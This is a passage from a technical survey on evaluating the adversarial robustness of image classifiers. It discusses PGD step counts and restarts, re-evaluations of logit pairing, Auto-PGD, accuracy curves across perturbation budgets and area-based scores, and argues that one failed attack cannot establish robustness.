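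Carlini and colleagues recommend testing whether an attack uses enough steps by doubling the number and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They say that white-box attacks with an epsilon of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but they mention a case that needed a million. They also observe that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so an auditor has no security reason to stop early.

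A plot of accuracy against the number of steps gives more information than a single doubling of the step count. It takes almost no extra computation, because the auditor can record the step at which each image first fails and read the accuracy at every earlier step from one long run. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the accuracies after one to seven steps were 65.51%, 52.80%, 46.74%, 44.89%, 43.84%, 43.43% and 43.19%. The second step lowered accuracy by almost 13 points and the seventh by only 0.24, so the curve was flattening but still falling slightly. A curve that is still dropping steeply at its last point shows that the attack stopped too soon.

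More steps and more restarts are different ways to spend the same computing time, and a model can resist one but not the other. Mądry and colleagues tested both on an adversarially trained MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3 with steps of 0.01:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while going from one start to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points but took much more compute. Neither change alone caused all the misclassifications that the two caused together. An auditor who used one start and doubled the steps until accuracy settled would still have missed the images that fail only from other starts. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starts was effective in earlier work.

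Mądry and colleagues nevertheless had a reason to trust PGD. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using the loss gradient would find much better perturbations, and concluded that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. They tested networks with ordinary and adversarial training, and the losses did not cluster in the same way for some later defences.

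### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network on clean and adversarial versions of each image and penalising differences between their logits. On ImageNet at an epsilon of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks, compared with 1.5% for the best previous defence and 3.9% for their own version of ordinary adversarial training.

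Their ImageNet attacks had at most 10 steps of at most 2/255. A pixel value could therefore move by at most 20/255, enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget but not to cross the full width of 32/255. With a random start, about three values in eight would have started too far from the opposite edge to reach it.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first increased the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, changing nothing else. This reduced accuracy significantly, though they give no figure. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced its chosen wrong label for 98.6% of the images. The untargeted attack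 reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Their plots of the loss around test images show a bumpier surface than an ordinary network has, which meant the attack needed more steps but still succeeded.

The figures 27.9% and 0.6% describe different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in the original paper came from unreleased models. That paper describes an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. The re-measurement therefore shows that logit pairing can produce a network that looks robust under a short attack but isn't, though it does not establish what the unreleased networks would have scored.

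Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to more models and datasets. They included two methods from the original paper that take less computation and need no adversarial images during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives their MNIST results at a budget of 0.3 (76.5/255), on 1,000 test images.

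| Model | 40 steps of 2.55/255, 1 start | 200 steps of 50/255, 1 start | 200 steps of 50/255, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The settings in the first column are those Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. A researcher relying on them would have concluded that logit squeezing, which takes very little compute, classified seven in ten attacked images correctly. Using larger steps and more of them removed nearly half of that accuracy, and random restarts removed most of the rest. Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found that the final losses clustered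 tightly.

Adversarial logit pairing held up much better. On MNIST, its lead over adversarial training was 0.9 points, well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, under the strongest PGD attack, it scored 10.7%, against 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained models. That lead disappeared when training used only adversarial images, with accuracy at 6.4% with logit pairing and 6.7% without it. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but far less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed, and that even this gain might come from a distorted loss that hinders the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of another model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% with 10 steps to 10.0% with 400 longer steps and 3.6% with 100 restarts.

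### Why extra steps can be useless

With a fixed step size, each new perturbation depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it will repeat the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues found that this often happens when an image survives the attack.

A single pixel value shows how a cycle forms. Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the loss would be highest at a change of +7. At +8 the slope is negative, so the attack moves the value to +6, where the slope is positive, and then back to +8, skipping +7 each time. In a whole image, many values do this at once at the edge of the ball. The cycle usually takes two steps, but longer cycles also occur, especially on the small CIFAR images.

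Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve robust models from RobustBench with steps of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps per image, stopping whenever a perturbation recurred. For eight of the models, the median surviving image entered a cycle within 88 steps. On those models, the last steps of PGD-100 repeat earlier perturbations for most surviving images, and PGD-1000 adds nothing for those images. Of the other four models, two had medians of 442 and 578 steps. On the remaining two, both CIFAR-100 models, the median surviving image did not enter a cycle within the limit. On every model, the median successful attack took two or three steps.

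Stopping at a cycle gives exactly the same accuracy as continuing. On one large ImageNet model, both methods gave 58.15%, but cycle detection cut gradient computations from 29.1 million to 2.7 million. A cycle proves only that this run will never break the image, not that the image is robust. An image in a cycle will pass the doubling test at any number of steps, so an auditor learns more by restarting the attack from a new random point or with a different step size.

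When Doldo and colleagues did this on seven CIFAR models, jumping to a new random point after every cycle within a limit of 500 steps, accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. For these adversarially trained models, the cycles mostly wasted computing time and caused the attack to miss few errors. Mosbach and colleagues' results on logit squeezing show that the same can't be assumed of an unfamiliar defence.

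### Auto-PGD

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* had already proposed a remedy in 2020. Its attack, Auto-PGD, chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball at once, and each move also keeps part of the previous move's direction, which is known as momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. The step size is halved if either of two conditions holds:

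- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far and continues from there. It searches widely at first and more closely later. The second condition is meant to free it from cycles. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so Auto-PGD with 100 steps is not a continuation of Auto-PGD with 20. The attack could therefore succeed on an image in the 20-step run and fail on it in the 100-step run, even if the software is working correctly.

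Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which combined three step sizes with and without momentum. Using the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. Most of the models on which it did worse had uninformative gradients and happened to suit the extreme step size of 2ε. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that succeeded most often. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on the models of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES, and the loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD reached. Even a loss curve that stays flat for hundreds of steps can therefore mean that the step size is wrong.

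Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is generally stronger. Fixed-step PGD reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of their seven CIFAR models, with 500 steps per image and the cross-entropy loss. They also argue that the original comparison was unfair to PGD, because an attack that leaves a cycle as soon as it forms can fit more random starts into the same number of steps.

In four of the five cases where Doldo and colleagues found PGD stronger than Auto-PGD, the gap is suspiciously large. One model's accuracy was 62.02% under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD, and the gaps on the other three models were between 10 and 12 points. In the earlier comparison, Auto-PGD was the stronger attack by an average of less than one point over 43 models. Doldo and colleagues describe their test as a rerun on new architectures without tuning, but the model with the 7-point gap dates from 2019, before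 Auto-PGD existed. An error in how they ran Auto-PGD is at least as likely as a real weakness in the attack. They also did not combine Auto-PGD with the other loss that Croce and Hein had proposed, because they had seen only marginal differences between the two losses.

An audit can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute. Doldo and colleagues themselves recommend starting with fixed-step PGD, because it is fast, then using slower methods only on the images it fails to fool.

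### Looking at the whole path of an attack

Durgule's small study of August 2026 tested whether information from the intermediate steps of an attack, which final accuracy discards, could help. It used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and a network with only two convolutional layers. The study trained one copy of the network normally and two adversarially, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. It attacked all three with PGD-20, using steps of ε/4 and three random starts.

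| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then followed the attack step by step on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained models were nearly the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, so Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. The step at which each image first failed separated the models more clearly.

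The contrast between the loss curves and the accuracies is weaker than it looks, because they come from attacks at different budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models had similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% come from attacks at ε = 0.2. The experiment supports the conclusion that an attack's behaviour at one budget is a poor guide to accuracy at a larger one. Durgule also notes that one dataset and one small architecture can't support general claims.

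The study treats 20 steps as sufficient because the average loss had levelled off by then. But the average can level off while the loss on a minority of images is still rising towards an error, and a longer attack would break those images. Durgule recorded the step at which each image first failed, which is better evidence. If hardly any images first fail in the last few steps, more steps from the same starting point would probably add few failures, but if many do, 20 steps were too few.

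## Accuracy curves across epsilon budgets

PGD accuracy at 8/255 describes a model at one budget only. The model might lose most of its remaining accuracy at 9/255 or keep it until 16/255. An accuracy curve plots robust accuracy against ε, beginning with clean accuracy at ε = 0, so readers can look up the accuracy at whichever budget matters to them.

Each test image contributes one number to the curve. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier already mislabels the clean image. An image counts as robust at budget ε if dᵢ is larger than ε, which gives

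$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i>\varepsilon\right]$$

This restates true robust accuracy in terms of distances. An attack can overestimate these distances but cannot underestimate them, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) calls these plots "robustness curves" and proposes them as a replacement for "point-wise" measures at a single budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls them security evaluation curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the share of errors instead of the share of correct answers, so its curves rise where an accuracy curve falls.

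### Three ways to compute the curve

The simplest method is to run PGD at every budget on a grid, with the step size scaled to ε. Each run is a separate search, so a run at a large budget can miss an image that a run at a smaller budget broke. PGD tends to push pixel values to the edge of the ball, so the run at 8/255 mostly searches a different region from the run at 4/255. But a perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the auditor has to count every success at all larger budgets too. If PGD breaks 300 images at 4/255 and 420 at 8/255, but the second run misses 10 of the 300, the correct count at 8/255 is 430.

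Carrying successes forward also saves time, because an auditor who works upwards through the grid can skip images already misclassified at a smaller budget. But the curve can then never rise, even if something is wrong with the attack. A rise in the raw results is a useful warning, so it is worth attacking at least a sample of the images at every budget and checking those results before merging them.

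A binary search for each image takes fewer attack runs than a fine grid. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for attacks that need a fixed budget, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used it to draw curves for 16 models. Suppose the smallest perturbation that breaks an image is 9/255, and the auditor searches between 0 and 32/255. PGD succeeds at 16/255, fails at 8/255, then succeeds at 12/255, 10/255 and 9/255. Those five runs locate the distance to within 1/255, whereas a grid that fine would need 32 runs.

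When an attack fails, the search rules out all smaller perturbations. If PGD fails at 8/255 although an adversarial perturbation of 5/255 exists, the search never tests a budget below 8/255 again. The distance it returns still belongs to a real adversarial example, but it is too large. The images also need different budgets after the first run, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that some attack implementations can't give each image its own ε.

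A minimum-norm attack looks for dᵢ directly, so one run produces a distance for every image. The auditor sorts the distances and can then read the curve at any ε without attacking again. For a linear classifier with two classes, no search is necessary at all. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total. Risse and colleagues derive the smallest perturbation for any norm, which in ℓ∞ is

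$$d=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_j|w_j|}$$

The numerator is how far the total is from changing sign. The denominator is how much the total changes per unit of ε when every pixel value moves in the harmful direction.

Deep networks aren't linear, but the formula provides a starting guess. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used it to turn Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack. The attack starts with a ball just large enough to change the prediction of a linear approximation of the network. Whenever it finds an error, it shrinks the ball towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands the ball. The adjustments become finer as the run goes on.

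Minimum-norm attacks can get stuck too, and different attacks do best on different images. An auditor can run several and keep the smallest distance that they or PGD found for each image. The smallest successful perturbation may appear at any point in a run, but Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return only the last one.

### Curves that cross

Two hypothetical models are each tested on ten images. Model A misclassifies one clean image and first misclassifies the other nine at perturbation distances of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 14 and 20, in units of 1/255. Model B misclassifies two clean images and first misclassifies the other eight at 4, 6, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

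| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The image that model B first misclassifies at a perturbation distance of 4 counts as a failure at ε = 4, because the budget includes perturbations of exactly that size.

The curves cross twice. Model A leads on clean images, but B matches it at 1/255 and leads from 2/255 until the curves meet again at 9/255. A leads from 11/255 until its accuracy reaches zero at 20/255. An audit at 8/255 alone would show B ahead by 20 points, while one at 16/255 alone would show A ahead by 10.

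Real networks do this as well. Risse and colleagues measured errors on the full CIFAR-10 test set for five small networks. Converted to accuracies, their results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
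| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255. The one-point differences are too small to rank the methods, but adversarial training goes from 5 points ahead of the provable-bound method to 19 points behind it, far more than sampling error could explain. Where the curves cross depends on the strength of the attacks on both models. Risse and colleagues used a standard library's PGD with its default settings, so a stronger attack could move the crossing points.

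They also prove that two curves can cross any finite number of times. Given two lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The data lie on a line, with a wide gap between one class on the left and the other on the right. One classifier has its boundary at the left end of the gap and the other at the right end. Within the budgets considered, each classifier therefore makes errors only on the class next to its boundary, and the points of the two classes are staggered so that each classifier is more accurate at the budgets on its list.

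Some crossings between accuracy curves matter little in practice. Dong and colleagues compared a TRADES network with one from ordinary adversarial training, both trained at ε = 8/255. The TRADES network was more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). At 8/255, under an attack nearly the same as PGD, its accuracy was 56.8% and the other network's was 48.3%, so someone who expects attacks near the training budget would still choose TRADES.

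### Checks on a finished curve

Since true robust accuracy never rises with ε, any rise in the raw results means the attack at the larger budget failed to find some adversarial perturbations within that budget. A very small rise may come from different random starts, but a large one suggests a bad step size or a programming error.

The curve must also reach zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image, so an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Any classifier that gives at least two different labels therefore has a true robust accuracy of 0% at that radius. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until every attack succeeds. If the measured curve levels off at 20% instead, the attack is faulty. One possible cause is a fixed step size too small for PGD to cross a large ball.

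The limit is stricter at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey picture. The classifier gives that picture one label, so it can be right only on images that have that label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%, the same as random guessing. An auditor can add the grey picture to the attack with one extra classification.

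The ℓ2 limit depends on the dataset. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claimed median adversarial distance above 9 is not credible.

Auditors can also check the number of attack steps by plotting the PGD-20 and PGD-100 curves on the same axes. If the curves coincide up to 8/255 and separate after that, 20 steps were enough for the small budgets but not for the large ones.

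### Choosing the grid

The grid should include zero, the usual budget for the dataset, the training budget, and several values above and below the training budget. Training can move a network's decision boundaries to just beyond the training budget, which raises accuracy at that budget but adds almost none at larger ones. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in networks trained at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose accuracy curves changed slope near 0.1. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network, also trained at ε = 0.1, lost most of its accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2 and would have looked robust on a grid that ended at 0.1.

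Because the curve never rises, its value between two neighbouring budgets must lie between the two measured accuracies. In the ten-image example, model B scores 60% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255, so a reader with only those two points can't tell whether it fails at 9/255 or at 15/255. A sensible rule is to add budgets wherever accuracy drops by more than about ten points from one budget to the next. Scionis and colleagues did much the same by estimating each image's distance, placing nine budgets at percentiles of those distances, and adding the customary budget as a tenth.

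For a CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255, a reasonable ℓ∞ grid would be 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24, 32, 64 and 128, all divided by 255. The last value, just above 0.5, is for the grey-picture check. With a minimum-norm attack or a binary search, the distances already determine the whole curve, so the grid affects only how the auditor presents the results.

### The area under the curve

A curve is awkward to rank, so several papers reduce it to the area underneath. This area has a simple meaning. A single image contributes a height of 1 until ε reaches dᵢ and nothing afterwards, so its area is dᵢ. The area under the whole curve is therefore the mean distance:

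$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

In the ten-image example, model A has an area of 7.1 and model B an area of 7.0, in units of 1/255, even though B is 20 points more accurate at 8/255. The last two images on which A fails, at distances of 14 and 20, account for almost half of its area. The median distance, which such images hardly affect, is 6 for A and 9 for B.

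A coarse grid can also give the wrong area. If an auditor has only the six budgets in the table and joins the points with straight lines, the areas come out as 7.7 for A and 8.1 for B, which reverses the order.

Areas are most useful for comparing attacks on the same model. AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues built for this purpose, covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It limits the number of queries each attack may make, where a query is one pass forwards or backwards through the network, and keeps the best perturbation found within the limit. It then takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, which gives the lowest curve the whole collection can produce. Let C be the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which that lowest curve reaches zero, A* the area under it, and Aₐ the area that attack a gives up to ε₀.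 The attack's optimality is

$$\frac{C\varepsilon_0-A_a}{C\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The scores depend on the collection, so 100% doesn't mean that an attack found the true minimum.

According to *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. If the distances given for model A are the smallest known, Cε₀ is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and A* is 7.1. An attack with 90.9% optimality would then give an area of 8.1, close to A*, while one with 26% would give 15.2 and make the model look more than twice as robust as it is. Two auditors could therefore both truthfully report using Auto-PGD and publish very different curves.

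Areas under the curve are harder to compare across models because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, they also depend on clean accuracy, which differs between models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) argues that accuracy too low to be usable should not count. If a mail-sorting system costs more than it saves once it misreads over 5% of addresses, raising its accuracy under attack from 20% to 30% has no practical benefit. The paper therefore counts the area only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

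With a threshold of 50%, this score is 4.6 for model A and 6.4 for model B, a clear difference even though their full areas were almost equal. McCoppin and colleagues found that the threshold also changed which training budget looked best. With a threshold of 70% on CIFAR-10, a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets. Those networks were less accurate against small perturbations, and their gains came where accuracy was already below the threshold.

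The weakness of this score is its sensitivity to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 60% to 65% cuts model B's score from 6.4 to 4.6, because B's accuracy stays at exactly 60% from 6/255 to 9/255. The threshold should be based on the application, as McCoppin and colleagues say. For users with no application in mind, their default is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000, but few real systems could be useful at accuracy that low.

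### Thirty models and four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) is the largest recent study of whole curves. Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, they used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many places in the image changed.

They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, several of which they also ran from random starts or against particular wrong classes. An algorithm then divided a fixed number of queries among the attacks, repeatedly adding queries where they improved optimality most per added query. It chose the division using 17 of the models, and the result was tested on the other 13. The largest combination uses 12,000 queries per image to produce a whole curve, while AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 for a single epsilon budget.

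At the usual budgets, this combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models in ℓ2, 20 in ℓ1 and 13 in ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues report better results over whole curves, with the combination matching or beating AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models in ℓ∞. But they had AutoAttack results at only ten budgets per model and joined them with straight lines. Where a curve flattens out as it falls, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The differences in optimality were all under one percentage point, so this error could affect the comparison. For ℓ∞ at 8/255 or 4/255, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger on average.

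Model rankings changed considerably with ε. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across the budgets tested. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts overstate the instability because many of the models have similar accuracies. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the models in eighth and thirteenth place had accuracies of 66.7% and 62.7%, so a change of four percentage points is enough to move a model five places.

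Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that crossed beyond the customary budget. One ImageNet model led another by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets. Their tables imply that other pairs also cross, though not necessarily beyond 4/255. For example, the first model also beat a third at 4/255, by 54.1% to 51.3%, but the third has the larger area under its curve, so it must lead at some other budget. Still, there is little evidence that rankings at the customary ℓ∞ budgets are badly misleading for larger perturbations.

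Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index to rank the models without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. Together, these distances describe an imaginary model that matches the most robust model on every image. A model's index is the area under its accuracy curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. Suppose one model loses two images at distances of 3 and 9, and another loses the same two at 7 and 5. The imaginary model would lose them at 7 and 9. Its mean distance is 8 and each real model's is 6, so both real models have an index of 75%.

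The index uses the same denominator for every model in the pool, so it ranks them exactly as their mean distances would. It therefore has the same weaknesses as an area score. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, one model has an index of 60.4% and another 59.5%, but at the usual budget of 0.5 the first has an accuracy of 58.9% and the second 70.3%. Adding a strong new model to the pool can also lower the other models' indices, even though their robustness hasn't changed.

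The norm made a much larger difference than the budget. The table shows the index for each of five CIFAR-10 models, with its rank among the 20 in brackets.

| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
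| ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |

Each of the first four models ranks first in the norm it was trained on, but the model that ranks first in ℓ∞ is in the lower half under every other norm. The model trained on three norms ranks only fifteenth in ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve horizontally, but no such rule holds for deep networks. A report that claims robustness in two norms therefore needs a curve for each.

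The study also suggests that auditors can save queries when comparing a new model with an established one already tested at 12,000 queries per image. They can test the new model with 4,000 and reject it if its accuracy is already lower at every epsilon, since more queries cannot raise its curve. This comparison shows which model has the better measured curve, but not which is more robust, because a stronger attack might also lower the established model's curve.

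All seven attacks follow gradients and need white-box access. A defence that makes its gradients useless to an attacker could therefore get a high accuracy curve and a high index without being robust. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

### The case for one standard budget

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one epsilon budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range. There are good reasons to choose a single budget. Curves take more computation, as Risse and colleagues and McCoppin and colleagues both admit, and the difference is serious when one AutoAttack run on a CIFAR-10 model can take half a day. A shared budget also makes papers comparable. If one paper tests 6/255 and another 10/255, readers can't tell which model is better,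 and authors who choose their own budget may pick one that favors their method.

These arguments support always including the customary budget, but they don't justify leaving out the others. The extra computation can be modest, because the auditor can run the strongest available attacks at the customary budget and a less compute-intensive minimum-norm attack for the rest of the curve. The report should mention this uneven effort. Extra attacks at 8/255 break images that the minimum-norm attack would have broken only at 10/255 or 11/255, which creates a sudden drop at 8/255. A reader could mistake that drop for overfitting to the training budget.

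If the threat model fixes ε for a good reason, accuracy at that ε is what matters, and the rest of the accuracy curve mainly helps to check that the attack works. If the budget is only a convention, showing that one model is more robust than another requires the curve, or at least results at budgets well below and above the conventional one. Dong and colleagues go further and advise researchers to use curves as their main measure.

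### Budgets at which the label becomes doubtful

An error counts against a classifier only if the original label is still correct for the perturbed image. Carlini and colleagues say that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. Low accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 51/255 is therefore not evidence of a weak model.

Risse and colleagues looked for an objective limit on epsilon by measuring the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, which was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. A classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness from half this distance onwards, not from the full distance as they conclude, because the image midway between the two lies within both epsilon balls and can't be given both labels. That puts the limit at about 34/255 for CIFAR-10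 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. This limit is weak because it concerns only the closest pair, and a classifier could fail on one of those two images and still be robust on all the others.

On CIFAR-10, even the customary budget of 8/255 may allow perturbations that make an image's original label invalid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. (2024) trained the model at the top of the leaderboard. AutoAttack fooled it at this budget on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the perturbed images. Bartoldson et al. considered an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. For 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

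On this evidence, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study shows that some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see, but its figures are rough. All three people who labelled the images belonged to the research team. On average, they were 25% less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean versions. However, their results imply that they also mislabelled roughly one in ten clean images, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise even before they were perturbed. The estimate of human accuracy also assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly under attack.

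The corrected accuracy of 79.49% is probably too high. AutoAttack returns one successful perturbation per image, and even if that one fools people, another within the same ball might fool only the model. Removing the image ignores that possibility. The correction also removes only images that the model got wrong, so it can only raise the score. The 727 images are specific to this model. According to earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce images that fool people, so a less robust model attacked at the same budget might have far fewer invalid images.

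The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether people can still recognise the picture. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs with partly transparent geometric patterns, which change pixel values by far more than the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. Even with the strongest patterns, six people choosing among ten classes were right more than 93% of the time. An auditor therefore can't work out from ε alone where the labels stop being reliable. Auditors could better estimate where to mark that point on the curve by showing people outside the project a sample of the perturbed images at each of the larger budgets.

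## Why one weak attack cannot support a claim of robustness

An accuracy curve is only as reliable as the attacks behind it. The argument against treating one failed attack as proof of robustness has four premises:

1. A model is robust on an image at budget ε only if no allowed perturbation makes it misclassify that image.
2. An attack is a search that tries only a few of the allowed perturbations.
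3. A search can fail because there is nothing to find or because it searched badly.
4. Defences often make attacks search badly.

It follows that a failed attack does not establish robustness on its own.

The first premise restates the definition of true robust accuracy. A defender could avoid it by claiming only that a model resists PGD-20 with particular settings. One run is enough to check that claim, but it offers no assurance against attackers who choose another method. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry, in which one successful attack defeats a defence, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Mądry and colleagues borrow a middle course from cryptography and suggest limiting the claim to attackers with limited computing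 power. That is still a claim about every attack within the limit, so testing one of them doesn't establish it.

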